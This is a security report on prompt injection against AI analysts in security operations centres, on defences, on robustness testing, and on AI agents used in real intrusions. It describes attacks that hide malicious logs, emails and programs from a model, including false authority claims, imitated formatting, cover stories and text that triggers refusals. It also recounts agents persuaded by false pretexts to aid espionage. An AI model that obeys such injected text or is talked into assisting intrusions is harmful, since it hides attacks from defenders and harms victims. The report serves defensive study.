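Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, from May 2026, covered 48 combinations of four kinds of injected text, four levels of defence and three tasks. The model had to label a log entry, summarise it or recommend a response. For each combination, they generated 200 entries, 120 of them malicious, and added the text to one field of each malicious entry. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. These were the success rates with no defence:

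| Injected text | Attack labelled benign | Summary misleading | No action recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order disguised as encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plain orders, the best-known form of prompt injection, never produced a wrong label, probably because developers train models to resist them. A false claim of authority, such as a note from a "SOC admin" that the entry is on an approved list, hid 68% of attacks.

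The simplest defence marked each field and told the model that the text inside was untrusted. A stronger version also filtered out phrases typical of injections. Another version kept the marking and constrained the model's output to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. The average attack success rate across all tasks and kinds of text fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with constrained output.

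That average makes the defences look better than they are, because half the results in it come from kinds of text that hardly ever worked. An attacker would use the kinds that work, so the next table gives the success rate of the text that worked best in each case.

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average over all text and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
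| Marking | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Marking and filtering | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Marking and constrained output | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

For labels, constrained output did worse than marking alone. It takes effect only after the model has read the false claim, and Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having fewer possible answers led the model to choose "benign" more often. They did not test filtering and constrained output together.

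The percentages are a poor guide to other systems. The model, gpt-4o-mini, is a small one from 2024 and had no tools for checking claims. The logs came from templates instead of a live network, and the attacker couldn't learn from failures. Results in this field also go out of date quickly. A simulated analyst that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research predicted that plain orders would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but the real rate was zero.

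### Why the task matters

A label is a single choice, while a summary involves many choices about what to mention and how to describe it. When imitated formatting corrupted 96% of undefended summaries, Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit "benign" labels among them. The summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. (The example they published does include the word "benign", so they probably counted only labels in a set form.)

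A summary might correctly report that one address sent 40 requests and that the server answered most of them with errors, but leave out that the requests contained database commands. An analyst might close the case because of that omission, and a program that checks summaries for false verdicts would not detect it.

Injected text corrupted recommendations less often than summaries, but each success produced advice to ignore a real attack. The possible harm is greater if the model can act. The security specialist Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that a model limited to summaries can misinform its reader, whereas one with access to tools or sensitive data might leak that data or take unwanted actions with the user's privileges. Cloud Assist had permission to look up a customer's cloud resources. Tenable warned that injected text could have made it search for badly configured ones and put the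 results in a link, although the researchers did not demonstrate this.

### Cover stories and newer models

Recent models are much harder to fool with fixed phrases. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, phrases such as "classify as benign" caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, to close one simulated attack, while Gemini 4 closed none.

Attacks succeeded more often when a language model wrote the text for fields that an intruder controls, such as a program's command line, and tried again after seeing each verdict. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks with no injected text. Of the rest, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 without injected text and 17% of the rest after one attempt; three more attempts added none. An outside attacker usually can't see a SOC's verdicts, but the first attempt doesn't depend on them. The 17%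 is only about four attacks, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The text that worked gave innocent explanations and contained no orders. One example was a claim that engineers had approved a debugger for an urgent repair, and another was a ticket number given as the reason for an action.

In *ALIBI* (2026), Choi, Jung and colleagues added a cover story to each of 50 malicious Windows programs, in a section that never runs. The story claimed that the program belonged to a real security product and explained why such a product would need its suspicious functions, such as capturing the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had judged 35 of the original programs malicious. With the cover story added, it judged 30 of those 35 benign, while direct orders changed none of its verdicts to benign.

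GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026, judged none of the 35 programs benign. However, GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of them a milder verdict than "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 15 a milder verdict. This could still delay an investigation in a SOC that handles the most severe cases first. The cover story did not cause all of these milder verdicts. Choi and colleagues had selected the programs using Gemini's judgements, and GPT-5.5 Pro had already rated at least nine of its 25 "suspicious" before the change.

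A cover story works better when it fits the evidence. In a simpler version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared 40% of the programs when the story described the malware as an academic sample, and 83% when it described the malware as a security product. The Linux programs behaved less like a security product, and the full attack got only 16 of 40 cleared.

### Text aimed at AI analysts in real attacks

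Attackers have for some time put instructions to AI scanners in their code, and the early attempts were crude. The security company Koi found a software package, posing as a code-checking tool, that contained a sentence asking AI scanners to forget everything they knew and accept that the code was "legit". The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads, but nothing indicates that the sentence helped the package spread, and Koi's scanner flagged the package because of it. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype that told the model to reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED", an instruction that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored.

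Phishing emails carry such text as well. A fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 hid instructions to classify it as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. A researcher told IT Brew about a few dozen emails in one week that hid harmless-looking text in tiny type, but said, "We did not see it work". *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a campaign whose hidden text imitated browser data and was written in the first person, as if by an AI system. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime Security, whose own AI analyst flagged the emails.

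Attackers' clearest success came from text that made models refuse to answer. Shai-Hulud is malware that spreads through software packages, and one sample from 2026 opened with a passage about weapons, written to trigger a model's safety filter. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) reports what happened when several systems were given the file. Safety filters stopped the analysis in every Claude setup tested and in the Gemini API. Gemini's chatbot, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model all identified the malware.

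A refusal helps the attacker only if the scanner treats a missing answer as a clean result. Cohen advises sending refused files to another kind of analysis or to a person. Cohen's evidence comes from his own tests, so it is unclear whether anyone has used the trick to get malware into an organisation.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that it links to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about expired access, a full disk and other faults, apparently to make an AI system abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether this works.

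Prompt injection attempts are probably becoming more common. IT-Online (2026) reports that Check Point's detections of long, malicious injection texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, though that count isn't limited to text aimed at security tools. Wilson had seen no evidence that prompt injection was a routine, large-scale email technique. Published cases probably understate how often it works, because security companies write about the attacks they catch.

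### Where each defence fails

SOC staff already worry about prompt injection. Thurner and colleagues left it off the list of risks they showed interviewees, but the interviewees kept bringing it up. Several defences are available, but none is complete.

**Marking data as untrusted** works best against text that contains instructions, and a cover story contains none. The model is supposed to use a program's name and command line as evidence, so telling it to treat them as data does not tell it that they are false. The models in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* were given that instruction and still accepted cover stories. Choi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a stronger warning, that attackers controlled the text in a file and that its claims needed checking. The number of malicious programs it cleared fell from 29 to 15 of 35.

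Filtering removes known phrases, but an attacker's cover story may contain only words that also appear in honest records. A filter strict enough to remove the story would also remove useful evidence. Searching for injected text is more useful for detecting attacks than for blocking them, since harmless files rarely contain messages to an AI analyst.

Conventional detection also helps. Cohen lists several signs of the Shai-Hulud sample that can be detected without a language model, including a package that should contain only definitions but runs a program when installed. Researchers quoted by SC Media found that ordinary rules still worked against a related campaign. But a cover story can affect those tools too. The additions that Choi and colleagues made hid 10 of 39 previously detected programs from Windows Defender, because they changed file features that Defender checks.

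**Constrained output**, which limits a model to set labels or prewritten sentences, stops it from passing on a phishing link or writing a misleading paragraph. The model can still choose the wrong label or sentence.

**Separating the model that reads from the one that acts** keeps the attacker's text away from the model that can do harm. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) presents a workflow with a similar division, though its aim was accuracy. One model summarises the logs and another reaches a verdict from the summary alone. The summary might drop an injected instruction, but if the first model leaves out evidence, the second cannot detect the omission. The division would protect better if the reading model could pass on only facts that a program can check, such as a network address or a file's digital fingerprint.

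**Limited permissions** reduce the damage from a misled model. The university SOC's agent can only read data, so an injected instruction to delete a log would fail. But closing an alert is also an action, and an agent that can close any alert could be misled into hiding an attack even if it has no other permissions.

The complete system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* therefore limits which alerts the model may close. A program calculates a risk score for each alert and sends those at 0.9 or above to analysts. Gemini 4 may close the others only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 attacks, of which 102 would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 also reached analysts, but in three further periods Gemini 4's decisions kept four attacks from them. An adaptive attacker then wrote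 cover stories for seven attacks that the model could have kept from analysts, and all seven still reached them. With only seven attempts, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 35%.

Much of that protection depended on attacks raising several alerts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts containing evidence of an attack, but in the first three periods each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In the earlier test of single alerts, the same limits only about halved the success of cover stories, to 30% against flash-lite and 8% against Gemini 4. A confidence limit also has no effect if the model always outputs the same confidence, as the small models trained for the study did. None of this helps with attacks that the detectors miss. The system found 14 of 81 attacks of types that nobody had tuned the rules for.

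**Requiring cited evidence before closure** means the agent must name the records that support a "benign" verdict. Agents do not yet do this well. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), eleven language models investigated simulated intrusions. On average, they retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attack steps provable from the logs, but their citations supported only 25.0%. A strict citation rule would probably send many cases back to analysts, which is safe but saves less time.

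A model can also cite a genuine record and still be misled, because the attacker may have written that record. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, no model cited an event absent from its evidence, yet the models closed many real attacks. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) assumes that attackers write part of the logs and argues for validating with fixed rules rather than trusting the model's judgement.

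Choi and colleagues propose checks of this kind for files. If a program claims to come from a security company, software can check its digital signature and tell the model whether the claim is verified, unverified or contradicted. They have not tested how well this works. A SOC could likewise look up a ticket number in the ticket system before the model sees it. The lookup would catch a made-up number, but not a real ticket created by an intruder who had taken over an engineer's account.

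## From test results to a judgement on a live system

Checking ticket numbers or limiting which alerts an agent may close stops only some attacks. Someone still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use, often using test results that cover only its parts.

### What belongs in a robustness claim

A vendor claiming that a model is robust should specify the system and its configuration, the attacker's means, the maximum failure rate, and how quickly somebody will notice a failure, because "the model is robust" alone gives a buyer almost nothing to check.

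The claim has to cover the whole system because a good model can depend on a weak one, as Gmail's PDF scanner depended on Magika. The configuration matters because developers often alter a model before running it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), warns in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that compressing a model to save computing power preserves its weaknesses and adds new ones. A test of the original therefore does not cover the compressed version.

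The attacker's means can change the result completely, as the two attacks on the malware detector AdvDA showed.

Beaugnon and Chifflier's *Machine Learning for Computer Security Detection Systems* defines assessing robustness as measuring how much detection falls when attackers slightly modify what they do. That drop should be reported with the starting detection rate. A detector that falls from 60% to 58% loses less than one that falls from 95% to 85%, but it misses nearly three times as many attacks.

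The claim should include time because intruders do more damage the longer they go unnoticed. If 5% of attacks get in and the SOC takes ten days to notice, intruders get an average of 12 hours inside per attempted attack. If 20% get in and the SOC notices within two hours, the average is at most 24 minutes.

### Everything an outsider can influence

This example uses an invented company with 2,000 staff. Its mail filter blocks messages that look clearly malicious, delivers those that look clean and holds the rest. A language-model agent reads each held message, looks up the sender and the links, and either releases the message or passes it to an analyst. If a malicious message gets through, the company relies on staff to report it and on the EDR software on its laptops.

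All of this belongs inside the system boundary, including the analysts and the code that connects the parts. Evtimov and colleagues had full access to the deployed systems they attacked. They often found the weakness in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so more accurate models would not have fixed it.

The assessors then list every part that an outsider can influence:

| Part | What an outsider controls | What could go wrong |
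|---|---|---|
| Message parser | The structure of the message | The parser misses an attachment that the recipient can open |
| Filter | Text, links and attachments | The filter scores an attack as clean |
| Link check | The page behind the link | The page turns malicious after the check |
| Sender reputation | The history of a domain the attacker owns | Months of harmless mail earn a good score |
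| Triage agent | The message and any web page the agent opens | A cover story persuades the agent to release the message |
| Retraining | Some of the mail that the filter learns from | The next version learns to pass similar attacks |

The web pages are easy to overlook, because the agent fetches them itself and they never pass through the filter.

### The attacker, and what testers may know

The company's threat model might describe an outsider who wants to get one working malicious message into any inbox. This attacker knows which products the company uses, can send 20 versions of a message from new addresses, and learns only whether each one arrived. This threat model leaves out insiders and hijacked supplier accounts, so the company would have to test those separately.

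Testers should know more than this attacker so that they can spend their time on attacks instead of on working out the design. Their result then still holds if the design leaks. Testing at several levels of knowledge also shows which secrets the defence depends on. Ponte and colleagues attacked their Windows malware detector with no inside knowledge, with the signatures, with the static model, and with both. Attacks prepared in advance worked on the complete system more often when the attacker knew more.

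### Parts first, then the whole path

Testing single parts takes few resources and shows where a fault lies, but it can underestimate or overestimate the security of the whole system. Ponte and colleagues explain that an early stage may disrupt an attack meant for a later one, which makes the system stronger than the tests suggest. Attackers can also concentrate on the few samples that pass every stage, which makes it weaker than the tests suggest.

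In the company's system, a message can reach an inbox in two ways:

share that arrives = share delivered by the filter + share held × share of held messages that the agent releases

Suppose testers send 200 known attacks unchanged. The filter blocks 180, delivers four and holds 16, and the agent releases one of the 16, so five attacks (2.5%) arrive. An attacker who rewrites the messages can change all of these shares at once. If the filter holds half of the rewritten messages and the agent releases 40% of those, 20% of all rewritten messages arrive through the agent alone, which nobody could have predicted from the results for unchanged attacks.

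Averages over several attack methods also understate the risk. If three methods each work on a different 20% of messages, the average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 60% of them. Ponte and colleagues therefore counted a sample as successfully attacked if any method worked.

### Letting testers adapt, and counting the cost

The testers then need time to design adaptive attacks on the system. NIST says that researchers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves, but that many evaluations are less rigorous because this work is slow and difficult. The company should also use testers who did not build the system, because designers miss their own mistakes.

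Security engineers call the effort an attacker needs the work factor. Hours of skilled work, messages sent, domains registered and money spent measure it better than the altered bytes that Nasr and colleagues counted. Testers should record the effort needed for the first success separately from the effort needed to repeat it. A trick that takes a week to find and a minute to reuse requires little effort per target from someone who attacks hundreds of companies.

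### Detection, recovery and updates

Whenever a test message arrives, a tester opens it on a monitored laptop, as a deceived employee might, and runs a harmless program that imitates malware. The SOC should not know about the test. The testers time how long the SOC takes to notice, remove every copy of the message and block the next one.

The company cannot rely on the model to detect attacks on itself. NIST cites a proof that detecting inputs designed to fool a model is as hard as classifying them correctly. Other signs of an attack may be easier to detect, such as 20 near-identical messages from new domains or a laptop contacting an unfamiliar server.

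Responders also need records of what the agent read and did. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop stressed access to evidence and clear responsibilities among vendors. It also reports that NIST plans to revise its incident-response guide for AI systems. Before an incident, the company should find out whether the agent's vendor keeps such records and will share them.

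Any update to the filter, the agent's model or its instructions can invalidate the results. The team can replay its saved attacks quickly, then give testers a day or two to find new ones. Fixing what they find may take much longer. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems in which other software depended on the pattern of a model's outputs. Engineers had to run old and new versions side by side, so known weaknesses stayed open for long periods. The researchers found it faster to leave the model unchanged and put separate defences around it.

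### A one-page verdict

After these steps, the assessors could put their verdict on a single page. Every figure in this example is invented.

| Item | Finding (invented) |
|---|---|
| System | Filter version 4.2 and the triage agent, with settings and model version frozen during the test |
| Attacker | An outsider who knows the design, sends up to 20 versions of each attack and learns only whether each one arrived |
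| Not covered | Insiders, hijacked supplier accounts, phone calls |
| Testing effort | Two outside testers for 15 working days |
| Unchanged attacks | 5 of 200 arrived |
| Adapted attacks | 6 of 40 scenarios succeeded, four through the filter and two through the agent |
| Upper limit | 27% of similar scenarios, for these testers and this budget (95% confidence) |
| Attacker's cost | 11 hours to the first success, 30 minutes to reuse it on another recipient |
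| Detection | The SOC noticed five of the six, the slowest after three hours, and had not noticed the sixth after five days |
| Recovery | 25 minutes to remove all copies, two days to correct the filter |
| Decision | Keep the filter. The agent may no longer release messages that contain links or attachments |
| Valid until | The next update to either component, or six months |

Both attack messages that the agent released contained links, so an analyst can read messages with links instead of the agent. The detection result comes from only six cases, so the SOC's true detection rate could be as low as 42%.

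### Why passing tests does not limit an attacker

The 27% limit does not apply to real attackers because, like the 3 ÷ n rule for clean audits, it requires a random sample. The assessors could pick 40 scenarios at random from a longer list, but a real attacker chooses what to send next.

Suppose one in 10,000 possible rewordings of a message gets past the system. If testers try 300 at random, the system will block all 300 about 97% of the time. The 3 ÷ n rule then puts the share that gets through below 1%, which is correct for random rewordings. An attacker who tries rewordings on a private copy of the product has a 63% chance of finding one that gets through in 10,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 30,000. The attacker then sends only that version, and nearly every message arrives until somebody notices.

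An attacker who learns from each response would need far fewer attempts. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. A low failure rate in tests means such prompts are rare, but a determined attacker may still find one.

A single successful test attack still proves that a way past the system exists. Several successes establish the least that attackers can achieve, so Ponte and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on their system's robustness. If testers run an attack program with a fixed method on randomly chosen malware, they get a valid success rate for that program, which they can use to compare two products or two versions of one.

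Testing also leads to repairs. NIST concludes that testing can close many routes of attack and make attacks too difficult or too much trouble for some attackers, but it advises organisations that trust models with high-stakes decisions to consider other measures too.

Some claims do not depend on sampling. If ordinary code blocks the agent from releasing any message with a program attached, engineers can check that code, and no cover story will change what it does. The company can strengthen its claim by moving decisions from the model to code like this.

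### What a buyer can do without access

Most buyers cannot inspect a vendor's model, but they can negotiate the terms of a trial. They need written permission to attack the product and share the results, a separate test account, and a timed verdict for every message. They should also ask the vendor to identify the version under test, give notice of model changes, and commit to a deadline for fixing any bypass they report.

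The buyer can then plant attacks, resubmit what the product catches with small changes, and count the attempts. The EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus products flag by agreement, shows only that a scanner is switched on. A harmless imitation of malware can make a good detector appear to fail, because the detector may correctly recognise it as harmless. A specialist firm can send real malware to an isolated mailbox instead.

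Independent product tests cover part of the rest. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, runs antivirus products against collections of malicious and harmless files. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE replays the known techniques of particular intruder groups and publishes which steps each participating product detected. AMTSO, an association of security vendors and testers, sets standards for conducting and documenting such tests.

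These tests help rule out products that miss ordinary malware or raise too many false alarms. Ponte and colleagues, citing AV-TEST, note that public comparisons use closed sets of samples and do not assess robustness. A good score is therefore no evidence that a product would withstand the kind of attack that often got past 11 commercial antivirus products. The tests also do not cover the buyer's own settings or how quickly its SOC would respond.

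### What guidance and law ask for

None of the main documents sets a numerical pass mark for robustness. NIST's voluntary guide classifies attacks and defences and recommends measuring accuracy and robustness together, because improving one can harm the other. No current defence stops every prompt injection, so the guide suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text. They could, for example, divide the work among models with different permissions.

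NIST is also preparing broader advice on AI and security. Its draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It warns that flaws in AI systems are harder to find, verify and diagnose than those in other software, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data. NIST now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

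*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a finished standard from the European standards body ETSI. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal and include evaluating threats, testing, regular security updates and monitoring. A companion document covers how to assess whether a system conforms. The standard also refers readers to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which assessors can use as a checklist for deciding what to test.

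Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and include measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

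| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Published in March 2025 | No |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025; NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November | No |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Adopted on 8 December 2025; deadline for national adoption was 30 September 2026 | Only if a contract or law requires it |
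| MITRE ATLAS | Public catalogue | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products | Yes, for high-risk systems |

Article 15 probably does not cover an ordinary company's mail filter. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control among the high-risk areas. Even for critical infrastructure, the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk safety components. A tool that monitors employees' behaviour to find insider threats could fall under employment, so a company considering one should take legal advice.

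### Disclosure and secrecy

Secrecy can have defensive value, as it did for the signatures in Ponte and colleagues' system. Evtimov and colleagues found that designers of deployed systems preferred to keep the details hidden. The researchers also set out the case for openness, which is that even well-guarded secrets leak and outside reviewers find flaws the designers missed.

The Gmail researchers made a sensible compromise by publishing only after the fix was in place and describing the method without releasing their attack code, which universities can request. Vendors whose products run on customers' own computers may need a longer delay before publication, because customers install updates at different times. Evtimov and colleagues propose a shared public database of failures, like the one for ordinary software flaws, so that one organisation's discovery can help others.

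The invented company could give its testers full details of the design, report each bypass to the vendor immediately, and share the findings with similar organisations after a fix. It can keep its alert thresholds and planted messages private, because it can change them if they leak. If the claim holds only while something stays secret, the verdict should specify what must stay secret and how long the company would need to replace it.

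## What machine learning changes in an intrusion

The attacker in the invented company's threat model could send only 20 versions of a message, because writing messages and registering domains takes a person time. AI agents can do much of that work, and since 2025 some intruders have also let them operate inside victims' networks. These agents have mostly used techniques that security teams already knew, but they have worked faster and attacked more targets at once than the same number of people could.

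### Three intrusions run largely by agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and persuaded it to help by claiming to work for security firms testing defences.

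In the second quarter of 2026, Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, investigated an intruder who had taken over one organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal login details from others. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published the case in September, and Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes its account. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack that came to light the same month. Unit 42 investigates intrusions for the security company Palo Alto Networks.

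| | Anthropic's case | Google's case | Unit 42's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent aim | Espionage | Money | Ransom |
| Victims | About 30 targets, a handful breached | One organisation, then many others through its cloud systems | One company |
| Time | One to four hours to find and exploit a flaw | Under six hours to plan, build and run the campaign | Under ten hours |
| What people did | Chose targets and approved the main steps | Gave a coding chatbot a prompt and written instructions | Set goals and made the consequential decisions |
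| What they got | Internal data and credentials | Thousands of credentials | Administrator credentials and cloud keys |

Unit 42 estimates that people would normally have needed about two weeks for the same attack, though no human team attacked the same network for comparison. The agents would be more than 33 times as fast if all 336 hours of those two weeks are counted, or eight times as fast if people worked ten eight-hour days. Unit 42 also compares the attack to the work of several teams, without giving their size, so the saving in labour could be much larger than the saving in time.

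The intruder used more than 50 techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, but no previously unknown software flaw. A long list of techniques is weak evidence of an unusual attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The spies in Anthropic's case used 30 techniques, and several accounts that the researchers rated low-risk used more. The spies stood out because their software linked the techniques and let the agent choose what to do next.

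### Finding targets

In Anthropic's case, people entered the names of the organisations to attack. Claude then catalogued hundreds of their services and kept separate notes on each target, so one group of operators could examine many organisations at once. Scanning programs could already list exposed machines, but a model can also interpret the results and select which ones to examine further.

Machine learning mainly changes the scale of attacks at this stage. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* describes a campaign in August 2026 against customers of PaperCut, which makes print-management software. The attackers used models to test known flaws and compile target lists, then attacked hundreds of organisations.

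Investigators can overstate how much labour machine learning saves an attacker. In a separate case, Unit 42 found a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent, running on the DeepSeek model, sampled about 100 of 25,209 possible targets and checked around 40. Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That estimate seems far too high for a search of this size, much of which an ordinary script could have done.

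### First access

AI agents now write and run attacks on flaws that software makers have just fixed. A patch protects only those who install it, and anyone can compare the code before and after to see where the flaw was. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) said it had not observed fully autonomous pipelines in use against real targets. By November it had found one that covered this stage of an intrusion. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), a system on an exposed server compared versions of popular web applications, looked for the flaw behind each patch, wrote an attack and launched it without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims.

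A person had still set up the system and given it access to the models. The finding also covers the discovery and exploitation of flaws, not every stage of an intrusion. GTIG expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

The biggest change here is that attackers can work faster, which leaves defenders less time to install a patch. According to GTIG, as reported in NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, a recently fixed flaw gives a model a small set of material to study, such as code versions and release notes. Finding an unknown flaw requires a much broader search.

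Novel attacks are rarer, but they do occur. Larsen, in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, reports that GTIG has for the first time found criminals with a zero-day exploit (one that uses a flaw with no patch) that it believes AI helped develop. Google says the criminals planned to use it widely and that its discovery may have stopped them. GTIG's count of zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026, but the count does not separate out those made with AI, and one high month could be chance.

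The agent running on DeepSeek compromised nothing at this stage. It tried to exploit flaws in two products, but the systems it found did not have the settings the attacks needed. Its owner, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The manual attacks used different flaws, so the results are not a fair comparison of the person and the agent. The agent also accidentally published its owner's working files on the internet, which allowed Unit 42 to study the operation.

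### Stealing credentials and moving between systems

Once inside, an intruder usually needs passwords or access keys to go further. In Unit 42's ransomware case, the attacker had agents search the company's source code for them. Claude tried stolen credentials on one system after another and worked out what each could open, although the operators had to authorise their use. It sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work, so people had to check its results.

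Models do this work faster and at a larger scale, because it requires reading large amounts of text and running many small tests. GTIG found a server that criminals used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services.

The evidence on movement between systems is more mixed. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network. Some accounts may have been banned before they got that far, and the data do not include attackers who used other companies' models or ran their own. The study also has no comparable figure for intruders working without AI, many of whom never reach a second system either.

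Use shifted towards work inside networks. Between the first and second halves of the year, searching for accounts became 8.9% more common and automated removal of data 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12%. The share of accounts rated at least medium-risk rose from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

One operator can now direct a lot of activity after a break-in. IT-Online reports an intrusion into nine Mexican government agencies in which one person used two commercial AI tools. The tools ran 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about 156 a session. The figures come from Check Point, which was citing industry reports.

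### Taking data

Stolen databases are often too large for a person to read quickly. In an attack on one technology company, Claude extracted records, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that a typical database theft takes the agent two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. The operator reviewed the findings and approved what to take. Guru and colleagues add that a person directed the final download, which suggests that the operators kept the decision about what to take even when they delegated most of the work.

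The attacker Unit 42 described also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the victim's security, listing dozens of weaknesses it had exploited. A skilled tester would once have needed days to write such a document. People still decided what to demand and negotiated the ransom.

### How much skill an intruder still needs

In November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source framework that runs agents through several stages of an intrusion. The framework lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once, according to a bureau statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Guru and colleagues likewise found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an account's technical sophistication and the rest of its risk score.

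Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reached a different conclusion from logs of attackers' prompts. Novices could make malicious tools, but the tools did little and the novices struggled to improve them. One operator with little programming knowledge got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, then spent much of the conversation trying to get help fixing it. Skilled attackers built far more capable systems.

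The two sets of findings measure different things. Anthropic's score combines an attacker's intent, the help a model could give, and the actual or potential harm. It does not measure whether the attack worked, whereas Talos could see what people had built. Most plausibly, models let beginners attempt more kinds of attack, while experts still get better results from the same model.

### What stronger models add

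Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two abilities an attacker needs: finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the second ability. Claude Mythos Preview, the model used in Project Glasswing, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

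The gain in finding flaws was less clear. After Project Glasswing began, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But the project included up to $100 million in free AI use, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched more. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are fewer false reports overall and better judgement of which flaws matter.

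These results fit the real cases, in which attackers mostly exploited flaws others had found. A model that is better at building attacks shortens the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes, even if the model is no better at finding flaws.

Benchmarks are less informative about attacks on a defended network. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

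### Shorter breakout times

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another system. CrowdStrike puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*.

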